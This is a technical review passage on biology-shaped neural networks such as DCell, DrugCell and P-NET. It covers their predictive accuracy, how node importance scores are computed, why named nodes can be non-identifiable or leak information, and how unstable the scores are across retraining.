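According to the Ideker Lab, which developed DCell, each genotype in its data lacked a few genes, typically two. DCell has 20 to 1,075 nodes per term, according to *Modeling Structure in a Cell*, a reader's notes on the original paper. Ma and colleagues found that 484 subsystems, about a fifth of the total, accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. Many of the mechanisms the model suggested were unexpected, and some followed simple logical rules. The comparison in the table comes from *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, in which Crawford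 and Greene (2019) judged DCell about as accurate as an unconstrained network and easier to interpret.

DrugCell has two branches, and a final set of layers combines their outputs. The ontology-shaped branch takes the mutations of a cancer cell line as input and has six nodes for each process. The other branch is an ordinary network that takes the drug's chemical structure as input. Its nodes are unnamed, so only the model's representation of the cell's biology can be inspected.

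The correlation of 0.80 overstates how well DrugCell predicts responses to any particular drug. Some drugs kill most cells and others kill few, so a model can achieve a high overall correlation largely by learning how strong each drug is. A doctor choosing patients for one drug needs to know which cells respond to it. When Kuenzi and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each of the 684 drugs, the median was 0.37, compared with 0.35 for the elastic net and 0.18 for a network given only the tissue a cell came from. The correlation exceeded 0.5 for 30% of drugs. The unconstrained network in their comparison had the same numbers of nodes, layers and connections, so the result suggests that the biological wiring neither reduced nor improved accuracy.

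Kuenzi and colleagues used the named nodes to choose drug combinations. For paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that acts on the cell's internal scaffolding, many of the top-ranked processes unexpectedly concerned metabolism. They treated lung-cancer cells with paclitaxel and 2-deoxyglucose, which blocks the breakdown of sugar, and the combination worked substantially better than either drug alone. Another highly ranked process led them to combine paclitaxel with bortezomib, but the two drugs counteracted each other. A high rank therefore indicated that a process affects the drug's action, but not in which direction. Combinations derived from a standard comparison of gene activity in sensitive and resistant cells did not succeed, which suggests that the network captured information the simpler analysis missed.

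P-NET distinguishes 680 primary prostate cancers from 333 advanced ones that had become resistant to hormone treatment. Its inputs pass through one layer of genes and then five layers of pathways. Each gene node takes three inputs: whether the gene is mutated, whether the tumour has extra copies of it, and whether copies are missing. Elmarakeby and colleagues count 3,007 pathways. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained the published model in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023) and count 3,073.

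The masks reduce P-NET to about 71,000 weights in total. If every gene node were connected to every input, the first layer alone would have 9,229 × (27,687 + 1) weights, or about 256 million.

Elmarakeby and colleagues added a small output unit after each hidden layer to make every layer useful by itself. Each unit makes its own prediction, and P-NET's final prediction is the average of them all. These units also let the genes influence the final prediction without going through the pathways, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the pathway nodes contributed to it.

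On held-out tumours, P-NET did better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. In two outside collections of tumours, it correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones. Patients whose primary tumours it misclassified as advanced cancer were more likely to have their disease return, as measured by blood tests (p = 0.00008).

Elmarakeby and colleagues also trained a dense network, meaning one with all links between neighbouring layers, that had as many weights as P-NET. P-NET's average AUC was higher at every sample size they tried, and significantly higher up to 500 samples. But the dense network was seriously handicapped, because with 27,687 inputs and only 71,000 weights, its first layer had room for just two or three nodes. A second comparison network, with as many nodes as P-NET, also did worse, but it had 14 million weights, far too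 many for about 800 training tumours. Neither comparison shows whether P-NET did better because of the biology or merely because it had few links. Testing P-NET against a network with the same number of links placed at random would distinguish these explanations.

The laboratory work on P-NET tested MDM4, a gene that the network had ranked unexpectedly high and that is known to inhibit the tumour suppressor TP53. In an earlier screen of 17,255 gene constructs, excess MDM4 had made prostate-cancer cells resistant to enzalutamide, a hormone-blocking drug. When Elmarakeby and colleagues disabled MDM4 in four cell lines, 50 to 80% fewer cells survived. A drug that blocks MDM4 worked better on cells with an intact TP53 gene, as expected. These experiments are good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer, but weaker evidence for the network's design, because a simple count would have shown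 that extra copies of MDM4 were much more common in the advanced tumours. The experiments also didn't test any of the pathway nodes that set P-NET apart from other models.

### How node importance is computed

A node importance score extends the idea of an attribution from the inputs to the hidden nodes. P-NET uses a method called DeepLIFT, which compares the prediction for a case with the prediction for a reference input and divides the difference among the nodes of a layer. If t is the output for the case and t₀ the output for the reference, the scores Cᵢ of the nodes in any one layer satisfy

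t − t₀ = Σᵢ Cᵢ.

In the four-gene network, if the reference is a tumour without mutations, its output is 0, so the scores in each layer must add up to 1.1. In the pathway layer, base-excision repair receives 2·0.5 = 1.0 and mismatch repair receives 0.1. In the gene layer below, OGG1 receives 1.0, UNG 0, MSH2 0.6 and MLH1 −0.5. Mismatch repair looks unimportant only because the scores of its two mutated genes nearly cancel, so a researcher who reads only the pathway layer would miss both genes.

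To rank the nodes for a whole dataset, Elmarakeby and colleagues add up each node's scores over all test tumours, then take the absolute value of the sum. Because they add the scores first, positive and negative scores can cancel. A pathway that raises the output by 0.3 in half of the tumours and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half gets a total of zero, although it affects every prediction.

Pathways with many links tend to score highly. To correct for this, Elmarakeby and colleagues divide a node's score by its number of links if that number is more than five standard deviations above the average. A pathway therefore loses most of its score as soon as its number of links passes the cut-off. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that even after this correction, the scores can change when the network is retrained.

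DCell and DrugCell use a different measure, the relative local improvement in predictive power (RLIPP). For each term, researchers fit two simple linear models to predict the outcome, one from the values of the term's own nodes and the other from the values of its subterms' nodes. The term scores highly if its own values predict better. RLIPP therefore measures how usefully a term combines its inputs. A term that only passes on a strong signal from one subterm gets a low RLIPP score but may get a high DeepLIFT score, so the two methods can rank the same network's nodes very differently.

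Sada Del Real and Rubio prefer DeepLIFT because RLIPP considers only a term and its immediate subterms. To check SparseGO's DeepLIFT scores, they used them to train a second classifier to predict how a drug works, and cross-validated it on 265 drugs with known mechanisms. This tests the scores more systematically than following up a few top-ranked nodes in the laboratory, but the classifier may succeed by finding any pattern in the scores, even if the individual node names are misleading.

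### A hierarchy of medical codes

Ontologies can also shape a network without determining its hidden links. *GRAM* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2017) does this with a graph-based attention model that predicts a patient's future diagnoses from the health records of past visits. The records list diagnoses as codes, which a hierarchy groups into increasingly broad categories. Many codes are so rare that a network can't learn much about them individually.

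GRAM gives every code and every category a vector of learnable numbers, e. It then represents code i by a weighted average of its own vector and those of the categories above it:

gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼeⱼ.

The sum runs over the code itself and its ancestors. The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and a small network trained with the rest of the model computes them. For a common diagnosis, most of the weight can stay on its own vector. A rare form of heart disease might have a weight of 0.1 on its own vector, 0.6 on its immediate category and 0.3 on a broader one, so that its representation uses what the model has learned from related diseases.

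In GRAM, the hierarchy determines which categories can contribute to a code's representation, and the amount each contributes is learned in training. If it fits the data, αᵢᵢ can approach 1, and the ontology then has almost no influence on that code. P-NET cannot bypass the ontology in this way, because a gene can only connect to a pathway through a documented link. After the averaging step, GRAM passes the codes to an ordinary recurrent network, which processes the visits in order and has no named nodes. GRAM's weights αᵢⱼ show how general a category the model used for each diagnosis, but not how the diagnoses combine into a prediction.

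Choi and colleagues report that GRAM predicted diseases that were rare in the training data with 10% higher accuracy than a plain recurrent network. It also improved the AUC for predicting heart failure by 3% while using about a tenth of the training data. The gains are largest where individual codes have too few cases, as expected from how the method works.

### When these networks predict well

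Results from the three biological networks suggest that wiring a network to an ontology improves accuracy mainly when data are scarce. DCell and DrugCell, trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of cases, only matched unconstrained networks, while P-NET's advantage was clearest with fewer than 500 tumours. Selby and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which a constrained network can represent fewer functions but may generalise better within the system it was designed for. The error bound of Pukdee and colleagues implies the same trade-off for explanation constraints.

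Crawford and Greene give an example in which following an ontology hurt a network's performance, or at least missed a chance to improve it. DeepGO predicts a protein's functions from its sequence, using a network that follows the hierarchy of the Gene Ontology. Its developers later got better results with a network that ignored the hierarchy. The newer model also used each protein's similarity to proteins with known functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the hierarchy.

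The developers of P-NET studied more directly when these networks perform well in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025). They generated artificial data and varied the number of samples, the strength and type of the signal, and the sparsity of the features (how rarely a feature differs from zero). Small samples and weak signals limited performance, and extreme sparsity reduced it the most.

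One explanation is that the derivative of the loss with respect to a gene's weight is proportional to the gene's input value, so a case in which the gene has no mutation contributes nothing to learning that weight. If one patient in 200 carries a variant, a training set of 800 patients has about four cases from which to learn its effect. The ontology can't make up for this, because it supplies only the link, and the weight must still be learned from data. Sparse inputs are less of a problem when there are enough training examples. DCell's genotypes typically lacked only two genes each, but with roughly 6,000 genes in yeast and 12 million measurements, each gene was missing in thousands of cases.

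SparseGO's results fit this account. A typical cell line in DrugCell's data has mutations in 73 of the 3,008 genes, so about 98% of the inputs are zero, but the activity of most genes varies between cell lines. When Sada Del Real and Rubio replaced mutations with gene activity, accuracy improved, although the new input also covered about five times as many genes.

In the simulations, P-NET also used linear signals in preference to non-linear ones. In a linear signal, each gene adds a fixed amount to the outcome, and logistic regression can detect it too. Researchers often justify deep ontology-shaped networks on the grounds that they might find interactions between genes, but this result suggests that the networks tend to overlook such interactions when a simpler signal is available.

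The same study then used data from real patients and added inherited (germline) variants to the mutations that tumours acquire. Inherited variants affect the risk of aggressive prostate cancer, so biologists have reason to expect a benefit. P-NET performed poorly on the inherited variants alone, which are very sparse, and adding them to the tumour data did not improve prediction. According to the study, it did improve the ranking of genes and the interpretation of the model. That interpretation is harder to check without better predictions to support it.

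The most recent design avoids some of these limits by learning from all the measurements rather than from the outcome alone. *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration* describes a pathway activity autoencoder for breast cancer. Each pathway has its own small network, which takes only the measurements of that pathway's molecules and computes a single activity score. A decoder reconstructs all the original measurements x from the scores, and training minimises the squared error (x̂ − x)², where x̂ is the reconstruction. This step needs no diagnoses or survival times. A simple model such as logistic regression then predicts the cancer's subtype from the pathway scores.

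The researchers trained a model on each of the 63 possible combinations of six kinds of molecular data. Combining several kinds improved the predictions. Gene activity, protein amounts and levels of microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) contributed most. Mutations, the sparsest of the six, were not among the top contributors. In a separate series of 2,560 models, the researchers randomly switched off some pathways during training. This made repeated runs agree more closely, but switching off too many reduced accuracy.

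## Why a named node need not measure what its name says

In an ontology-shaped network, many different sets of node values can produce the same predictions. This is the same non-identifiability as in the duplicated blood test, but it is harder to notice here because every node is named after a real process.

### Rescaling a node

In the four-gene example, halving the weights into the node for base-excision repair and doubling the weight out of it left the output unchanged. The same is true for every tumour and every hidden node, because

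v·σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) = (v/c)·σ(cw₁x₁ + cw₂x₂ + cb)

for every positive number c, as long as σ replaces negative values with zero. A researcher comparing the original network with the rescaled one would find base-excision repair twice as active in the original.

If σ is instead an S-shaped curve that is symmetric around zero, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a node leaves the output unchanged, so a high value may mean that the process is weak. When a term has several nodes, as in DrugCell, swapping those nodes along with their weights also leaves the output unchanged.

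### A gene in two pathways

Many genes belong to more than one pathway. Suppose pathway A contains genes 1 and 3, pathway B contains genes 2 and 3, and the output is the sum of the two nodes. Without σ, the network is linear:

A = x₁ + p·x₃

B = x₂ + q·x₃

A + B = x₁ + x₂ + (p + q)·x₃.

The data determine only the sum p + q. If it is 2, gene 3's effect can sit in either pathway. For a patient with mutations in all three genes, the possibilities include:

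| p, q | Pathway A | Pathway B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5, −3 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

With (2, 0), pathway A appears to be the main reason for the prediction, and with (0, 2), pathway B does. This is a bigger problem than rescaling, which changes a node's value but not how much the node adds to the output.

A non-linear σ that replaces negative values with zero rules out (5, −3), because a patient with mutations in genes 2 and 3 would then get an output of 5 instead of 3. But it has no effect when p and q are both positive or zero, because mutations are coded as 0 or 1 and so neither node ever receives a negative input. Every split between (2, 0) and (0, 2) therefore remains exactly tied.

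The tie disappears if each gene has only one path to the output, which requires every gene to belong to only one pathway and every pathway to have only one parent. The Gene Ontology doesn't meet this requirement, since "hexose biosynthetic process", for example, has two parents. A designer could delete one of gene 3's links, but choosing which one to delete would mean assuming the answer.

Predicting a second outcome can also break the tie if the two pathways affect the outcomes in different proportions and each has a gene of its own. Suppose pathway A has a weight of 1 for both outcomes, while pathway B has a weight of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. We can work out these proportions from the effects of genes 1 and 2. Gene 3's effects on the two outcomes are p + q and p + 3q. If these are 2 and 4, p and q must both be 1.

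### A student with its teacher's wiring

Nobody knows the correct pathway values in real tissue. In *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, Caranzano, Sanavia and colleagues (2026) therefore generated outcomes from a "teacher" network with known weights. They trained a "student" network to predict those outcomes so that they could compare the internals of the two networks.

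The student had noise-free data, the right type of model and exactly the teacher's links. It reproduced the teacher's outputs perfectly but recovered neither the gene-to-pathway weights nor the pathway activations (the node values). The same thing happened in classification, regression and survival prediction, and with other biological structures and network depths. Caranzano and colleagues point out that the widely used networks of this kind are also trained without any constraint on those weights or activations. Those networks also have noisy data and an incomplete ontology.

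The paper concludes that a transparent architecture doesn't make a model's mechanism interpretable. How serious this is depends on how the student differs from the teacher. If the weights were only rescaled, the student wouldn't recover the teacher's weights, but this wouldn't mislead a researcher who only wants to know which genes matter most within a pathway. It is a much bigger problem if the student assigns a shared gene's effect to the wrong pathway.

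Work on ordinary networks is more encouraging. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli and colleagues (2024) show that the weights into each node can be identified up to their sign or scale, depending on the activation function σ. To recover the weights of one network, the teacher, their method trains several larger student networks to imitate it and looks for sets of incoming weights that recur in all of them. It recovered the teachers' weights and layer sizes with less than 10% extra nodes.

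But *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) states the condition for such recovery, that student and teacher agree on every possible input. Someone who reverse-engineers a network can feed it any input. In the three-gene example, a large negative value for gene 1 would switch pathway A off, and the response to gene 3 would then reveal q. Patient data can't include such an input, because the number of mutations is never negative. This restriction probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. If so, measurements of gene activity, which vary continuously, should determine a network's internals better than mutations do.

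### Rankings that survive

Some internal quantities stay the same when the weights change:

| Quantity | Rescaling a node or reversing its sign | Moving a shared gene's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the node | Change | Change |
| Node value | Changes | Changes |
| Strength of the node's correlation with the real process, ignoring sign | Same | Changes |
| Node's contribution to the prediction | Same | Changes |
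| Gene's total effect on the prediction | Same | Same |

A ranking of nodes by their contributions can therefore stay the same even when the weights change, as long as the effects of shared genes do not shift between pathways. A ranking of genes by total effect is more reliable, because it depends only on how inputs map to outputs.

Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, using a simulation of how side shoots grow on a plant. In the simulation, 1,600 genes influence sucrose and three hormones (auxin, cytokinin and strigolactone), which together determine how long a bud takes to grow out. The network had one named node for each substance. Its designers gave it the links but not the equations, and trained it on 1,994 plants to predict only the growth time.

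On 20,000 new plants, the absolute correlation between the node values and the true amounts was 0.93 for sucrose, 0.88 for auxin, 0.87 for cytokinin and 0.15 for strigolactone. The sign of the correlation flipped at random between training runs, but its strength stayed stable.

Kontolati and colleagues ranked the nodes by setting each one in turn to a standard deviation above and below its mean and recording how far the average prediction moved. Rescaling a node or reversing its sign does not change this measure. Sucrose and cytokinin came first, then auxin, with strigolactone far behind. This order matched the substances' real influence in the simulation.

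Strigolactone had little influence because its effect was already saturated, so changing its level hardly affected the growth time. Training therefore had almost no information from which to learn its value. The node values were accurate where the process mattered for the outcome, but we may learn very little from a low-ranked node about the process it is named after.

Four nodes with perfectly known links are an easier case than P-NET's roughly 3,000 pathways. Results on real maize were mixed. In a network with about 1,000 nodes named after genes, many of the influential nodes correlated with the measured activity of their genes, but the second most influential, named after *zap1*, correlated only weakly. Earlier studies had linked *zap1* to flowering time. The correlations partly result from the network's design, since Kontolati and colleagues linked genetic markers to a gene's node because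 those markers predicted the gene's activity.

Even if the weights were certain, the explanation might still be uncertain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched the network exhaustively and found 85 different parts that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tried to match two candidate algorithms to its internal values, and 159 matchings passed a standard intervention test without error.

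Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. It might only need to predict the effects of interventions correctly. By that standard, the drug combinations that Kuenzi and colleagues derived from DrugCell's nodes were a more relevant test than any comparison of weights.

### Constraints on signs and weights

A designer can easily prevent rescaling by requiring the squares of each node's incoming weights to add up to 1. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the outgoing weight can make up the difference. One documented fact per node is enough to fix the sign. For example, if a gene is known to promote a process, the designer can require its weight into that process's node to be positive.

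Shared genes are harder to deal with. In the three-gene example, requiring p and q to be positive or zero excludes (5, −3) but leaves every split from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Penalizing the squares of p and q gives (1, 1) after every retraining, even if the true split is (2, 0). Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that P-NET's interpretations vary when it is retrained, but even perfectly stable interpretations could be wrong.

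Such a penalty helps identify links that shouldn't exist. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) modelled cell signalling with a network in which each weight represents an interaction between two molecules. At each penalty strength, they added 100 random links to each of 50 models. When the squared penalty was strong enough, training shrank the random links more than the documented ones. They call this test necessary but insufficient for trusting a model, and think perfect recovery unlikely. Telling random links from real ones is also easier than dividing an effect between two real links.

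Fixing every weight into pathways A and B at 1 before training makes the model identifiable. Genes 1 and 2 then determine how much each pathway counts, and gene 3's effect has to equal the sum of the two pathways' effects. If gene 3's real effect is different, the model fits badly.

Fixing the layers above the named nodes does not guarantee that the nodes measure what their names say. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study "reasoning shortcuts", where a model predicts accurately from wrong concepts. These can occur even when the developer supplies the final rule. Suppose a cell dies when exactly one of two repair processes is broken. A network given this rule can mark every broken process as intact and every intact one as broken, and still predict correctly in every case whether the cell dies.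 Bortolotti and colleagues derive conditions that rule out such solutions, but in their experiments existing methods often failed to meet them, even with several remedies combined.

### Measured labels for the nodes

A more direct remedy is to measure what a node is supposed to represent and train the node to match. Concept bottleneck models work this way. One part of the model computes a set of named concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a second part predicts the outcome from these concepts alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Joint training minimises

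λ·(error in ĉ) + (error in ŷ).

In a standard test with bird photographs, the concepts are 112 visible traits and the outcome is one of 200 species. A user who spots a wrong concept can correct it to get a new prediction. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

Labels can resolve the shared-gene problem. In the three-gene example, measuring pathway A in enough patients would determine p, and q would follow from the known sum. Kontolati and colleagues tried this on their simulated plants by adding the penalty λ·Σ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a node and the measured amount of its substance. All four nodes, including the one for strigolactone, then correlated strongly with the true amounts of their substances.

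When there were few plants to train on, the labels also made predictions more accurate. Labels for half the plants worked almost as well as labels for all of them, but labels for only a tenth did not improve predictions. On the maize data, the labels did not improve accuracy. Forcing the nodes to match the measured values exactly, instead of only correlating with them, made predictions worse.

Few biological networks can use this remedy on a large scale. A laboratory can measure the concentration of sucrose, but many Gene Ontology terms name processes that have no single measurable amount.

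### Concept leakage

A node can agree with its label in every case and still carry other information, which the rest of the network then uses. This is concept leakage. Suppose an outcome y occurs when either of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, is present, and the node for c₁ takes these values:

| c₁ | c₂ | y | Node for c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

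If values above 0.5 count as "present", the node is right about c₁ every time. But its value is also enough to predict y perfectly, since y occurs whenever the value is above 0.25, so the final layer can ignore the c₂ node. If a user sees the 0.4, knows that c₁ is absent and corrects the value to 0, the prediction changes from right to wrong.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained networks on a task of this form and saw a similar pattern, which grew stronger as they lowered λ. In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers. The model may therefore encode signs of spread in its value for the grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade would alter the recommendation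 for reasons unrelated to grade. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the value for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because the name helps predict "male".

Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical scores on both concepts and outcomes, then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The last column shows how much less accurate each model then was than a final layer trained on true concepts.

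| Data | How the model encodes concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated table | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| | Unbounded scores, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.139 |
| Solid shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

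In the last model, every concept was correct by the usual measure, and replacing the concepts with the truth still cost 67 percentage points.

Their concepts-task leakage score measures the excess information directly:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much knowing a concept reduces it. If c₁ and c₂ in the example are independent coin flips, the true c₁ removes 38% of the uncertainty about y and the leaky node removes all of it, so the score is 0.62. A companion score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true concepts do. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the accuracy lost in interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was lowest for photographs of skin lesions.

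Researchers don't agree on what counts as leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) counts only information about the outcome that is missing from the full set of true concepts. By that definition, the coin-flip example has no leakage, because c₁ and c₂ together determine y. The signs of spread in the biopsy example do count as leakage. The broader definition of Parisini and colleagues is more useful for reading or correcting individual nodes.

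They found several causes of leakage, including too little weight on the concept labels, an incomplete set of concepts, and encodings that can hold more than a yes or no. Raising λ reduces leakage but not to zero, and values above about 10 can harm predictions or increase leakage again. The reliable remedy is a "hard" bottleneck, in which the developer trains the two parts separately and rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it, so the decimals can't carry extra information. This usually lowers accuracy because the leaked information was improving the predictions. Almudévar and colleagues call the rounding an ad hoc fix in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

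A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs, with one training run each. The ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept as a vector scored 0.098. A model that predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts had the lowest score, 0.002. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats any route around the named concepts as a form of leakage. Kontolati and colleagues' design includes such a route, for genetic markers that have no link to a named node.

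An ontology's link mask limits leakage between nodes, because a node can't encode mutations in genes that have no path to it. But if OGG1 in the four-gene example also affects the outcome through a function that the ontology doesn't record, that effect can reach the output only through the node named base-excision repair.

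## How far node importance scores can be trusted

A ranking of nodes can stay the same while the weights behind it change, as it did for the simulated plants. Researchers can check whether this happens in a network with hundreds or thousands of named nodes by retraining it and comparing the scores. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) did this for models of signalling inside cells. They found that node scores changed between training runs and that well-connected nodes scored high whatever data the network received.

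### Knowledge-primed networks

The hidden nodes of a knowledge-primed network mostly represent individual proteins, and its links represent documented cases of one molecule regulating another. In a living cell, a signal travels from a receptor on the surface through signalling proteins to transcription factors, which switch genes on and off. The network runs in the opposite direction: it takes gene activity as input, passes it through nodes for transcription factors and signalling proteins, and predicts the state of the receptor. Fortelny and Bock's main test used 1,735 cells from a line of human T cells, a type of immune cell. The network predicted whether each cell's T-cell receptor had been stimulated, with a median AUC of 0.984.

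To score a node, they raised and lowered its value a by a tiny amount ε and measured how far the predicted probability f moved:

score = |f(a + ε) − f(a − ε)| / 2ε.

They took the absolute value because the sign of a hidden node is arbitrary.

Node importance scores were also tested on small simulated networks in which the important nodes were known. When two hidden nodes carried the same information, the trained network relied on one or the other by chance. Across repeated runs, the two nodes' scores had a correlation of −0.79, so a high score for one usually came with a low score for the other.

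Their remedy was dropout, a standard technique that sets randomly chosen nodes to zero at each training step. Because either node may be set to zero, the network has to learn to use both, and the correlation between the two scores rose to 0.99. In the T-cell network, a dropout rate of 10% raised the median correlation between runs from 0.737 to 0.912, while the median AUC fell only from 0.984 to 0.982.

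They also applied dropout to the input genes, because otherwise a node with one informative gene could score as high as a node with several. At a rate of 30%, a node that depends on one gene loses its information in 30% of training steps. A node with three equally informative genes loses all of its information in only 2.7% of steps, so the network learns to rely on that node more.

Dropout makes runs agree by spreading credit evenly among redundant nodes, but those nodes may not be equally important in the real biology. Strong dropout can also make the model worse, as Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2026) found with a breast-cancer autoencoder in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference*. The correlation between runs jumped at dropout rates between 70 and 80%. At higher rates, the models predicted worse, different pathways within one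 model had become more alike, and the runs agreed less on which pathways were most informative about the cancer's subtype. A high correlation between runs is therefore a poor target for tuning, because a network can reach it by losing the distinctions between its pathways.

### Why well-connected nodes score high

A few nodes in a biological network, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. Some are central to how the cell works, but others may have so many links partly because researchers have studied them more. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* points out that heavily studied drugs and their targets accumulate more recorded links.

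A node can get a higher score just because it has more links. Suppose every gene has the value 1 in stimulated cells and 0 in the others, and every link from a gene starts with a weight of 0.1. In a stimulated cell, a node with two genes has the value 0.2 and a node with eight genes has the value 0.8. The derivative of the loss with respect to a node's outgoing weight is proportional to the node's value, so at first the eight-gene node's outgoing weight changes four times as fast. That node tends to end up with more influence, although all the genes are equally informative.

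Fortelny and Bock saw this effect in a simulated network whose top layer had one node with two links to the layer below and another with eight. They generated inputs that all predicted the outcome equally well. The node with eight links scored higher than the one with two, and both scored higher than the nodes below them.

To correct for the effect, they trained one set of T-cell networks on real data and another on such uniform inputs, then compared each node's scores. The nodes that stood out on the real data included known regulators of T-cell signalling, such as the NF-κB complex. They report that without this comparison, the structure of the network would have dominated the scores.

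### Fifty retrainings of P-NET

Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied similar checks to P-NET, the prostate-cancer network built from Reactome pathways. P-NET's published code fixes two random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting weights, so everyone who runs it should get the same scores. *Toward trustworthy artificial intelligence in multi-omics* calls this reproducibility and distinguishes it from stability, the ability of results to withstand small changes. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reproduced the published scores, then tested stability by training P-NET with 50 other seeds on the same data and with the same wiring.

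The retrained networks predicted about as well as the original. Because a seed has no biological meaning, their node scores are as plausible as the published ones. Many nodes had similar scores, but a considerable number did not. In the fifth and sixth layers, the published network's top node came second in the retrained networks. Such a change would matter little to a biologist who follows up the ten highest nodes, but one who interprets only the top pathway could be relying on a result that depends on the seed.

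The differences were much larger in DTox, a network that predicts whether a chemical compound is toxic from the proteins it is likely to bind. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained it repeatedly on 500 compounds and computed node scores for 97 that had been active in a test for damage to mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The correlations between runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At −0.98, the nodes that score highest in one run score lowest in the other. The range doesn't show how common such reversals were, but a researcher who trains DTox only once can't tell whether another run would reverse the scores.

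They recommend averaging the scores of many runs. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* gives an idea of how many. It compares attribution methods on groups of ten networks that take single-letter DNA variants as input. For a typical variant, the standard deviation of its score across the ten networks was 38 to 46% of the mean, depending on the method. DeepLIFT, which P-NET uses, was among the less stable at about 45%. If runs are independent, averaging ten reduces that uncertainty to about 14% of the mean, and averaging 50 to about 6%. The scores of hidden nodes may vary more or less than those of these input variants.

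### Two controls for the wiring

Averaging removes differences between runs, but not any advantage that the wiring gives a node in every run. To measure this advantage, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained 51 P-NET networks on each of two kinds of artificial data.

The first control used artificial data in which every gene was mutated and had extra copies in every metastatic tumour, and was normal in every primary tumour. Each gene therefore predicted the label perfectly, and the AUC was close to 1. Because all genes were equally informative, consistent differences between node scores must come from the network's structure. Some nodes scored much higher than others, and the pattern was the same across runs.

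For the second control, Esser-Skala and Fortelny kept the real tumours but assigned the labels at random. A tumour's genes then predict its label only by coincidence, and the AUC on test data is about 0.5. A node's role in cancer therefore can't give it a high score. The scores were again consistent across runs and about as large as those from the real labels. Esser-Skala and Fortelny don't state whether they drew new random labels for each network. If all 51 networks shared one set, coincidences in those labels could explain part of the consistency.

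The controls are two extremes, since the network predicts almost perfectly with uniform inputs and can't predict at all with shuffled labels. Scores from the shuffled labels resembled the real scores more closely (a correlation of 0.48) than scores from the uniform inputs did (0.25), probably because the shuffled data still contain the real mutations. Training has more chances to change a gene's weight when the gene is mutated in many tumours, even if the labels are random. If so, scores from shuffled labels reflect both the wiring and how often each gene is altered, while scores from uniform inputs reflect the wiring alone.

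The choice of control affects which nodes look reliable. The highest-scoring nodes scored much higher on the real data than on the uniform inputs, but many lower-scoring nodes did not. The comparison with shuffled labels suggested that even some of the highest-scoring nodes got much of their score from the wiring.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used an analysis that was standard at the time but did not correct for the number of comparisons, and it found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing explanations of AI systems in the same way, by running the whole analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. A P-NET trained on random labels is such a system, and it still produces a consistent ranking of pathways.

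### Direct and indirect links

P-NET already reduces the scores of nodes with exceptionally many direct links, but Esser-Skala and Fortelny found the bias in these adjusted scores. The scores correlated strongly with reachability, the number of nodes whose signals can reach a given node by any path, and with betweenness, which reflects how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it. The correlation with the number of direct links was weaker.

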